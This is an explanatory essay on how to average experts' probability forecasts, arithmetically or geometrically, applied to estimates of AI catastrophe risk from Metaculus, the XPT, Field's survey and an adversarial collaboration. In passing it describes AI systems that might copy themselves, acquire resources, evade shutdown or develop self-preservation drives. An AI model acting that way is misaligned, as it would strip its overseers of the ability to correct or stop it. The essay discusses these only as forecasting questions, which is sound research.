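A scoring rule gives a forecast one score if the catastrophe happens and another if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the difference between the two is linear in the probability, so averaging it across forecasters and converting back to a probability gives the arithmetic pool. Under the logarithmic score, the difference is the log odds, so the same procedure gives the geometric pool. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* extends this correspondence to other proper scoring rules. It proves that the matching pool improves on the expected score of a randomly chosen forecaster by the same amount whether or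 not the catastrophe happens, and that no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement.

Neyman illustrates this with one expert at 10% and another at 50%. Here the scores are losses, so lower is better:

| Forecast | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Brier: random expert (average) | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Brier: arithmetic pool, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic: random expert (average) | 1.498 | 0.399 |
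| Logarithmic: geometric pool, 25% | 1.386 | 0.288 |

The arithmetic pool lowers the Brier loss by 0.04 in both cases, and the geometric pool lowers the logarithmic loss by about 0.11 in both.

This only guarantees doing better than a randomly chosen expert, which may still not be very good. If every expert greatly overestimates the risk of extinction, both pools will too. The theorem also doesn't specify which scoring rule to use, and if humans do go extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

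Neyman concludes that someone's reasons for preferring one scoring rule should also influence their choice of pool. The logarithmic score and the geometric pool both treat 0.01% and 1% as very different forecasts. Pooling each geometrically with 50% gives about 1% and 9%, respectively. The Brier score treats the two forecasts as nearly the same, and so does the arithmetic pool, which gives about 25% when either is pooled with 50%. Someone who thinks forecasters can't reliably tell 0.01% from 1% therefore has a reason to prefer the arithmetic pool.

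### Track records

Neyman doesn't recommend matching the pool to the score in practice, because he expects the geometric pool to be more accurate under either score. In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, he remarks that the arithmetic pool is far more common even though the geometric pool often outperforms it. The main study behind that remark is *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric pool was more accurate than the arithmetic pool and the median, and an extremized geometric pool had the best Brier score.

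A forecaster who goes by Simon M ran a larger test on 847 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus. Half of them had at least 78 forecasters. These are the logarithmic losses, with lower figures better:

| Rule | Everyone weighted equally | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.438 | 0.392 |

The geometric pool does slightly better in both columns. A loss of 0.409 corresponds to giving 66% to the correct answer every time, and a loss of 0.438 to giving it 65%. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule by more than switching from the arithmetic pool to the geometric one did.

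Mennen suspected that the geometric pool had won only because it usually gives more extreme probabilities, which helps when forecasters are underconfident. Simon M's figures suggest that Metaculus forecasters were considerably underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards. To test Mennen's explanation, Sevilla extremized both pools, using the best-performing factor for each. The geometric pool still had the lower logarithmic loss, though the Brier scores were identical. This suggests that underconfidence isn't the whole explanation, but Sevilla warned that he had chosen the factors after seeing the outcomes and that this was only one experiment.

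David Seaver found almost no difference between the rules in a 1978 experiment in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions. But their probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules usually give similar results. Sevilla's simulations suggest that when individual estimates run from 10% to 90%, the results typically differ by less than three percentage points.

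The Metaculus test has a similar limit. Simon M's script works with probabilities from 1% to 99%, in steps of one percentage point, so it can't show which rule is better for events less likely than 1%. Four of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave estimates below that. If the lowest possible answer had been 1%, as it is in the script, the arithmetic pool of their estimates would have been 17% and the geometric pool 6%. The actual geometric pool is 1.3%. Nearly all of the difference from 6% comes from two estimates at or below one in 100,000, and no track record shows how much weight such estimates deserve.

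## Treating the estimates as rival models of the world: the case for the arithmetic average

Two forecasters with the same evidence can give very different estimates if they have different world models, meaning connected sets of assumptions about how AI and society work. Suppose that in one world model, AI systems remain tools that people can correct, and the chance of a catastrophe this century is 0.01%. In the other, companies build systems that pursue their own goals and nobody can control them, and the chance is 50%. If exactly one model is right and both are equally likely, the chance of a catastrophe is 25%. This is the arithmetic pool of the two estimates, whereas their geometric pool is 1%.

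### The mixture formula

The 25% follows from the law of total probability. A catastrophe can happen with the first model being right or with the second being right. Both models can't be right at once, so the two probabilities can simply be added:

P(catastrophe) = P(model 1 is right) × P(catastrophe, given model 1) + P(model 2 is right) × P(catastrophe, given model 2).

For n models with answers p₁ to pₙ, and probabilities w₁ to wₙ of being right,

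P(catastrophe) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Statisticians call this a mixture. It has the same form as the weighted arithmetic pool, and *Softplus Regressions and Convex Polytopes* (2016) gives "mixture of experts" as another name for that pool. The weights in a mixture have to be probabilities, whereas those in a pool can stand for anything, such as how much the analyst respects each expert. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses the formula to combine statistical models, weighting each model by the probability that it is correct, given the data so far.

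The same result follows if the analyst will find out tomorrow which model is right. The estimate will then be either 50% or 0.01%, and today the analyst thinks these equally likely. A ticket that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens will therefore be worth either 50 cents or a hundredth of a cent tomorrow, an average of about 25 cents. An analyst who used the geometric pool would sell that ticket today for about one cent.

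Mennen, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, applies this to experts. Mennen supposes that one expert is well calibrated and has already taken all the available information into account, so the others' answers add nothing useful. The analyst doesn't know which expert this is, even after seeing all the answers. If an answer of 50% makes the analyst doubt the expert who gave it, the analyst has to change the weights before averaging.

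### Hedgehogs and foxes

People who generally prefer the geometric pool accept this argument. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt put the chance that he would ever straightforwardly prefer averaging probabilities at under 1%, but in the same comment he said that averaging them is exactly right when one estimate is correct and nobody knows which. He thought that in the usual situation, every estimate provides some evidence. Sevilla makes the same exception in his guidance on pooling. His example is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, made once assuming it will come from present methods and again assuming it will come from brain emulation.

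Sevilla's slogan is that the arithmetic average works for hedgehogs and the geometric average for foxes. The terms come from an old saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Here, a hedgehog reasons from a single model and reports its answer, while a fox considers several models, listens to other people, and reports an all-things-considered estimate. Hinton's own impression of above 50% is a hedgehog's figure, and his adjusted 10–20% is a fox's.

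Toby Ord thinks that experts who give extremely small probabilities are often hedgehogs. They might model a situation, calculate a probability of one in a trillion and report that figure without allowing for the chance that the model or the calculation is wrong. One commenter suggested interviewing such experts and giving the transcripts to good forecasters, who would act as the foxes and could decide how far to trust each expert's model. The forecasters' estimates could then be pooled.

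Treating experts as rivals can also discard what they know. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert gives the first bed a 0.04% chance and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The other does the same with the second bed. The arithmetic pool gives the third bed 49.98%, while the geometric pool gives it 94.6%. If both experts have good reasons for ruling out a bed, the monster is almost certainly under the third. The arithmetic answer would be correct only if one expert knew nothing, because the other's 49.98% for the third bed would then be right.

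The distinction between hedgehogs and foxes isn't sharp. A commenter on Sevilla's guidance pointed out that models can be more or less exclusive, and that a person's overall judgement is a kind of model too. Sevilla speculated in reply that the important factor is how much the information people are looking at differs.

Even foxes can give estimates that look like they come from rival models. Suppose two people both accept the two world models above, which give 50% and 0.01%, but one person gives the worrying model a 20% chance of being right and the other gives it 1%. Their overall estimates are then 10% and 0.5%. The arithmetic pool is 5.3%, the same as they would get by averaging their weights to 10.5%. The geometric pool is 2.3%, close to the 2.4% they would get by averaging the log odds of their weights. Each person can use the mixture formula to combine the models, but an outsider can't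 use it alone to combine the two people's estimates, because the right way to do that depends on why they chose different weights.

### Probabilities that add up

Mennen's second argument for averaging probabilities doesn't depend on one expert being right. It uses the earlier example of three events, here called A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric pool gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%.

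The same problem arises if we treat "A or B" as a single event. The experts give it probabilities of 75%, 75% and 50%, which pool geometrically to 67.5%, but the separate geometric pools for A and B add up to about 65%. The arithmetic pool gives each event a third and "A or B" two thirds. Arithmetic pooling preserves any linear relationship that holds in every expert's probabilities, including the requirement that they add up to 100%.

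One commenter defended rescaling the three results to a third each, arguing that the analyst knows exactly one of the events must happen and should update the averages on that knowledge.

Mennen replies that the estimate for A then depends on the other questions in a predictable direction. Asking about B and C as well raises it from 32.5% to 33.3%, and asking about them can never lower it, whatever the experts believe. An analyst who knows this ought to raise the estimate without asking the extra questions.

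The effect can be much larger than in Mennen's example. In an earlier example, two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 11%, and splitting the catastrophe into extinction and disempowerment lowered their geometric pool to 6.6%. Splitting the good outcomes has the opposite effect. Suppose one of them gives 80% to a future in which people build superhuman AI safely and 9% to one in which nobody builds it, and the other reverses those numbers. The geometric means are 26.8% for each good outcome and 11% for catastrophe, so after rescaling, the catastrophe gets 17%. The two people agree about the risk, but their geometric pool can be 6.6%, 11% or 17% depending on how an analyst lists the outcomes, while their arithmetic pool is always 11%.

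Sevilla at first counted the example of the three events against the geometric pool, but he later changed his mind on the grounds that merging outcomes isn't a natural operation in Bayesian reasoning. The statistician Dennis Lindley also argued in 1983 that marginalization, the property behind Mennen's objection, is a flawed requirement. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* notes that the arithmetic pool has this property and the geometric pool has external Bayesianity, and suggests that such properties may not settle the choice. The problem doesn't arise in a survey that asks everyone a single yes-or-no question, but it is serious for AI risk because researchers and journalists often switch between extinction, takeover and existential catastrophe.

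### The lottery test

The arithmetic average seems clearly wrong in the earlier lottery example, where it turns nine answers of 1 in 100 million and one of 1 in 10 into a 1 in 100 chance of winning. At those odds, a $1 ticket for a single $50 million prize would be worth $500,000.

A plain average gives the tenth person a 10% chance of being right, and nobody who understands lotteries would agree to that. With a weight of w on the tenth person, the mixture is

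P(win) = w × 0.1 + (1 − w) × 0.00000001.

The virus example has the same ten numbers. An analyst who knows that the tenth person checked a database might give that person a weight of 99%, and the mixture would then be 9.9%. The formula gives sensible answers in both cases, but only if the analyst sets the weights using knowledge that isn't in the ten numbers.

The weight on the tenth person in the lottery has to be extremely small, because the $1 ticket is worth buying if that person has more than a 1 in 10 million chance of being right. Even at one in a million, the ticket would be worth $5.50. With the mixture, the analyst doesn't need to ask whether a forecaster means one in a million or one in a billion, but may have to judge an equally tiny probability that somebody's model is right. The printed rules of a lottery make that judgement easy, but there are no such rules for AI.

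### Where the weights come from

For the two world models at the start of this section, the weights change the answer far more than the exact figure in the sceptical model does:

| Weight on the 50% model | Weight on the 0.01% model | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 49.5% | 47.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 45.0% | 28.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25.0% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 90% | 5.0% | 0.025% |
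| 1% | 99% | 0.51% | 0.011% |

With weights of 90:10 in favour of the sceptical model, the risk is still 5%, and at 99:1 it is 0.5%. The worrying model contributes nearly all of the risk in both cases. Changing the sceptical estimate from 0.01% to one in a billion would lower the 5% by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The two models contribute equally only when the weight on the worrying one falls to about 1 in 5,000. An overall estimate near 0.01% therefore requires near-certainty that the worrying model is wrong.

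We can't set these weights by counting how many people hold each model, for the same reason that headcount was a poor way to weight the XPT's groups. If nine people hold the sceptical model and one holds the worrying one, inviting ninety more sceptics lowers the equal-weight average from 5% to 0.5% without any new argument. If all ninety-nine sceptics rely on the claim that present methods can't produce superhuman AI, and that claim is false, they are all wrong.

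A large majority is still some evidence, especially if its members examined the claim independently and could easily have rejected it. But the analyst has to judge how independent they were. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) models a decision-maker who consults experts because adding a personal view would be inappropriate. An analyst who uses a mixture can't be neutral in this way, because equal weights are also a judgement about who is likely to be right.

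Past accuracy would be a better basis for the weights. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* describes weights based on how well each forecast performed over a training period. This method works for models of AI risk only if they make different predictions about observable events. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one implies a 5% chance of catastrophe every year while the other implies 0.01%. The mixture gives a risk of 2.5% in the first year. After twenty years without a catastrophe, the first model's weight has fallen to 26%, and the yearly risk to 1.3%. But many worried people expect the danger to begin only when AI surpasses human abilities. Their model also predicts survival until then, so years without a catastrophe before that point are no evidence against it.

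The formula also assumes that the list of models includes the right one. If the analyst gives 40% to each of the two models and 20% to the possibility that both are wrong, the two models contribute 20 percentage points to the risk. The remaining 20% could add between 0 and 20 points, depending on how high the risk is if both models are wrong. Giving the two models 50% each hides this uncertainty.

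### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to estimate the risk from historical comparisons instead of personal forecasts. He collected reference classes, which are groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might resemble, and worked out how often the events in each group ended in catastrophe. He then combined the results with both averages, using weights he chose himself. These are his figures for human extinction within fifty years:

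| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species lost to a more capable newcomer | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Extinction from a threatening invention | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Deaths extrapolated from current AI systems | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| All classes combined | 3.75% | 0.032% |

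Freitas-Groff's summary gives a mean risk of about 0.03% to 4%. The low end is the geometric average and the high end is the arithmetic average of the same data, so the hundredfold spread comes entirely from the choice of average.

The species class shows how such comparisons can act as rival models. About half of large animal species went extinct after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% chance of extinction if AGI resembles humans. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the others had caused. He therefore divides by eight to get 6.25% if AGI resembles a randomly chosen great ape, and by 450 to get 0.11% if it resembles a randomly chosen primate.

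With equal weights on those three comparisons, the arithmetic pool is 18.8% and the geometric pool is 4.0%. The comparison with humans accounts for 16.7 of the 18.8 percentage points. Dividing by eight takes the arithmetic average of one species at 50% and seven at zero. The geometric average of the same eight species would be zero. So the figures in his geometric mean already depend on an earlier arithmetic average.

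A mixture is a reasonable reading of these figures if an analyst thinks one comparison is right but doesn't know which. It is less suitable if AGI resembles humans in some respects and an ordinary invention in others, since each class then contains part of the relevant evidence. Either way, the result depends heavily on the weights. Freitas-Groff gives the species class the most weight, followed by known extinction threats, and gives far less to the rest. Someone who put 10% on the species class and 90% on known threats would get an arithmetic mean of 0.67% instead of 3.75%.

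He also gives less weight to classes that largely repeat one another, which avoids a version of the headcount problem. His species rows include separate figures for megafauna species, megafauna genera and large and medium-sized mammals, each followed by versions divided by the number of apes or primates. Counting every row equally would treat one episode of prehistory as many independent pieces of evidence. Critics call arguments over such choices "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep producing comparisons that suit it. Freitas-Groff answers that the exercise at least shows which comparisons a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

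Two of Freitas-Groff's rows need correcting before anyone reuses them. In each, the geometric mean is above the arithmetic mean although no value exceeds 50%, which is impossible if both means use the same values and weights. One is the row for deaths from current AI systems. Freitas-Groff fitted twelve statistical curves to past AI incidents, and nine gave a zero chance of eight billion deaths. He kept the zeros in the arithmetic mean but replaced them with the smallest positive value in the geometric mean. Making the same replacement in both gives a yearly arithmetic mean of 0.0032%, which is above the geometric mean of 0.0028%, as expected.

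The other row estimates how much of humanity's resources AGI might control within fifty years, by comparison with governments and companies. The arithmetic mean is 20% and the geometric mean is 29.4%. Freitas-Groff started from long-run shares as high as 99.9%, the proportion of people who are citizens of a state. The arithmetic mean of these shares was 40.1% and the geometric mean was 58.8%. The geometric mean can be higher because some of the shares are above 50%. He then halved both means to allow for an even chance that AGI would gain power too slowly to matter within fifty years. If he had halved each share first, none would have exceeded 50% and the geometric mean would have been lower than the arithmetic mean.

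The study's overall figures for AGI's control of resources also seem to contain a mistake. The geometric mean is 0.83% after ten years, 25.8% after fifty years and 3.3% in the long run, but the fifty-year figure should lie between the other two. The summary uses that 25.8% as the upper end of its average range, 16–26%, so readers can't treat the range as the difference between the two averaging rules.

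## Which description fits the disagreement about AI risk

Geometric pooling suits disagreement that comes from random misreadings of shared evidence, and arithmetic pooling suits disagreement between rival models. The two kinds of disagreement should look different in the data. Random misreadings would scatter the estimates around one peak in log odds, and people who compared notes would correct some of their errors. Rival models would produce a peak for each model, and people would keep disagreeing even after they understood each other. So far, estimates of AI risk have a single broad spread, as random misreadings would produce, but people have kept disagreeing, as they would if they held rival models.

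### One wide spread or two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute published the XPT's individual forecasts, so anyone can check them for peaks. Two of the 29 AI experts gave estimates of AI extinction by 2100 that were orders of magnitude below everyone else's. The other 27 estimates are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

An even spread over that range would put a third of people between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third above 10%. The median would be 3.2%, close to the experts' actual median of 3%. If the experts belonged to two camps, few would be between 1% and 10%. There is no sign of an empty middle, though a shallow dip could easily go unnoticed in such a small group.

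For the even spread, the arithmetic pool would be 14.5% and the geometric pool 3.9%. The two rules can differ almost fourfold even in a group with no camps, so a large difference between them isn't evidence of rival models.

The 88 superforecasters' estimates span about eleven orders of magnitude, even excluding estimates of zero. Most of them look tightly clustered near zero on a percentage scale, because half are below 0.38%, but they spread out on a logarithmic scale. In log odds, a superforecaster at 0.3% is much closer to an expert at 90% than to another superforecaster at one in a billion.

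Some of this spread probably reflects how unreliably people estimate tiny probabilities. The AI experts' forecasts for 2030 span about ten orders of magnitude, far more than most of their forecasts for 2100. Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains part of the difference, but two experts who answered one in a million and one in a billion could have had the same model in mind.

### Tools and agents

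In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for clusters of beliefs rather than numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Field reports two worldviews about AI. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, developers can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

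The evidence for these worldviews is a set of correlations between answers. These can't show that people fall into two camps, because a population that varied smoothly from relaxed to alarmed would produce the same correlations. Height and shoe size, for example, are correlated even though people vary smoothly in size.

The answers don't look strongly polarized either. For the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, the standard deviation was 1.19 points. It would have been 2 if half the respondents had chosen each end of the scale, and 1.41 if they had divided equally among the five options. Respondents could still form two milder camps, at "agree" and "disagree", with a standard deviation of 1.19. But 43% agreed with that statement and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth apparently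 agreed with both, although Field assigns these beliefs to opposite worldviews.

The survey also asked for agreement rather than probabilities, so it can't show whether the worldviews correspond to separate peaks in the distribution of p(doom) estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless cites Field as evidence of two polarized camps, one with a low p(doom) and one with a high one.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. The correlations are also modest. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems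 with different goals tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

Each participant also read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI, and none changed opinions much. Field takes this as support for robust worldviews, but a text that takes less than five minutes to read would rarely change a considered opinion, whatever the opinion is based on.

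### Four months of discussion

The XPT was a longer test of whether arguments change minds, and four months of debate barely moved the two sides. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically working through the evidence.

The puzzle comes from a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses. Aumann showed that rational Bayesians must agree if they begin with the same probabilities and their rationality and current beliefs are common knowledge among them. People who begin with different models don't meet the first condition, so they can keep disagreeing without anyone being irrational.

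Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions about the distant future because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. If this explanation is right, the lack of convergence is weak evidence that participants hold rival models, because stubborn people with the same model would also fail to converge.

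### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with fewer people and more support. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, whose XPT forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 were below 1%. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to give more than 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

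Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these questions would be answered by 2030.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three attributed this to policymakers' response to AI rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

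Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's version of the other side's arguments largely matched what that side had written. However, one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's main points, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

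Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have also led to limited changes of belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and about 41% gave more complicated answers.

The cruxes give more direct evidence about the source of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an ideal crux with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and below 1% otherwise. They differ only because Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they learn whether it has happened, they will almost completely agree.

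The participants generated about 250 ideas for cruxes and found nothing close to this. The question expected to help most was whether METR (which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Knowing the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about a twentieth, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

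| | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe if there is one | 1% | 25% |
| Risk if there isn't | 0.10% | 22.8% |

The groups disagree about how likely the finding is, but they disagree almost as much about the risk once they assume it has happened. Another question concerned a theoretical solution to aligning AI with human goals that most people who had studied it carefully would accept. Both groups gave this a 5% chance by 2030. It would cut the median concerned participant's estimate to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.10%. This is good evidence that the groups have different models, because they draw different conclusions from the same hypothetical facts.

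The small size of the expected change is weaker evidence. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%, so no crux could be expected to move the sceptics far. The participants also spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to beliefs about much more than AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, the reference class that Freitas-Groff weighted most heavily. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Commenters on the Institute's summary questioned whether this is a general difference in worldview. One pointed out that the concerned participants might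 trust such arguments only about AI, which would be special pleading. Another thought that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the other side.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the Institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that at least one of the following would happen in the next thousand years: human extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

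| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Arithmetic pool of the medians | Geometric pool of the medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 10% | 1.7% |
| Death of over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Any of the listed harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 35% | 35% |

On the last question, the choice of average makes no practical difference. A broader definition of catastrophe explains only part of why the groups' odds are closer there. In the middle row, asking about the death of 60% of humanity instead of an existential catastrophe cuts the ratio between their odds from about 210 to 47. The ratio falls to 1.6 in the last row, but the thousand-year question changes both the date and the harms, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

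Other answers suggest that timing is a large part of the disagreement. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But when the Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned participants' was 2045. One sceptic said that his estimate would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

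Many of these sceptics expect AI to become very powerful but think it will take centuries to displace humans, or that killing everyone would be hard. They therefore don't fit Field's picture of people who see AI as a controllable tool. A mixture of two models, one in which AI stays under control and one in which it doesn't, would leave out their view. A better set would include a model in which people lose control slowly, long after 2100.

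The agreement at 30% and 40% may also be partly superficial. When a question covers a thousand years, an answer near the middle of the scale may only mean "no idea", and two groups can both give one without having similar reasons.

### What the 38 resolved questions can settle

Accuracy on short-term forecasts could show which models deserve more weight. On the XPT's 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That difference, about the same as between the 50th and 57th percentiles, wasn't statistically significant. Participants' accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with any of their estimates of long-term risks.

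The questions about AI alone are more favourable to the experts. Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more:

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
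| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Under Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the relative weight of the experts' model by the ratio in the last column. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and if the two models started with equal weights, the experts' model would end at 98.5%. The results are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models underlie all of them. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the weight of the experts' model rises only to between 69% and 79%.

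These weights would raise the arithmetic pool of the XPT medians for AI extinction by 2100 from 1.7% to between 2.2% and 3.0%. But the benchmark results are evidence about how fast AI improves. They don't show whether powerful AI would escape human control, or whether it could kill everyone if it did. Someone could have predicted all these scores and still think the risk is negligible. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups expected powerful AI by 2100 and disagreed about what would follow.

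The other questions fit the sceptics' belief that the world usually changes slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Both groups also expected faster progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than there has been. The AI results, however, fit the concerned group's belief that AI is an exception. An analyst could therefore use the same 38 questions to raise either model's weight, depending on which ones seem most relevant to extinction.

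More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts' relative weight should rise ninefold, but if he hasn't, the superforecasters' relative weight should rise by only about 9%. Even a ninefold change would mainly reflect evidence about when AGI arrives, leaving open how dangerous it is.

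### Who took part and what they allowed for

The adversarial collaboration had two distinct camps partly because of how it recruited participants. The organizers looked for people with estimates below 1% or above 10%, which left out the range between, where roughly a third of the XPT's AI experts would be if their estimates were evenly spread. Even so, by the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. The organizers also chose to make the groups equal in size, so a pool of all 22 estimates wouldn't represent any wider population.

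Field's survey has the opposite problem, since it drew mostly on ordinary machine-learning researchers. Only about one in ten of them replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The survey probably included no more than ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded it. Their average answers differ sharply from everyone else's, but such a small group can't show what safety researchers in general believe.

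Anyone commissioning an estimate of AI risk has to choose which forecasters to ask, because even skilled forecasters may disagree widely. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared the XPT's superforecasters with Samotsvety, another forecasting group. The two groups had answered somewhat different questions, but the commenter thought their numbers were far enough apart to suggest a large disagreement.

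It is also unclear how many participants gave all-things-considered estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered the crux questions this way, but they use the phrase for forecasts that account for everything an event would reveal about the world. A participant could make such a forecast without allowing for the chance that their whole model is wrong.

Participants took the opinions of people like themselves seriously. The most informative crux question for each group was whether such people would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, compared with about 32% otherwise. The median sceptic's estimate would stay at 0.10%. Sceptics would respond much more to a change among superforecasters. The participants' estimates therefore already include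 some of their peers' opinions, so eleven estimates from one group provide less evidence than eleven independent estimates would.

If the sceptics' final median of 0.12% is an all-things-considered estimate, it leaves at most a 0.6% chance that the concerned group's 20% is right, because 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%. Some sceptics may be that confident, perhaps because they think AI couldn't kill everyone by 2100. Others may have reported only what their own model implies.

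The same calculation can't show whether the concerned participants adjusted their estimates for the chance that the sceptics are right. Someone at 20% might be ignoring the sceptics, or might have a model that implies 40% and give the sceptics an even chance of being right. If the concerned participants made this adjustment and the sceptics didn't make a similar one, averaging the two groups' estimates would count the sceptics' model twice.

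## Which average to use in expected-value and cost-benefit calculations

A government deciding whether to pay for a safety measure needs a probability to multiply by the stakes. Ord used a gamble to show how much the choice of average can matter. One option is worth 10 for certain. The other is worth 500 with some probability and nothing otherwise, and one expert puts that probability at 10% while another puts it at 0.1%.

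The gamble is the better choice if the probability is above 2%, because 2% of 500 is 10. The arithmetic pool of the two estimates is 5.05%, so the gamble is worth about 25. The geometric pool is 1.04%, which makes it worth about 5. Ord thought that taking the gamble was the better decision, and he tested this by lowering the second estimate:

| Lower estimate | Value with the arithmetic pool | Value with the geometric pool |
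|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.25 | 5.2 |
| One in a billion | 25.0 | 0.005 |
| Zero | 25.0 | 0 |

If one expert says 10% and the other says one in a billion, someone using the geometric pool would turn the gamble down even if the prize were 500,000. Ord called this crazy, arguing that a prize that large is worth pursuing if one expert says 10%, however low the other's estimate is.

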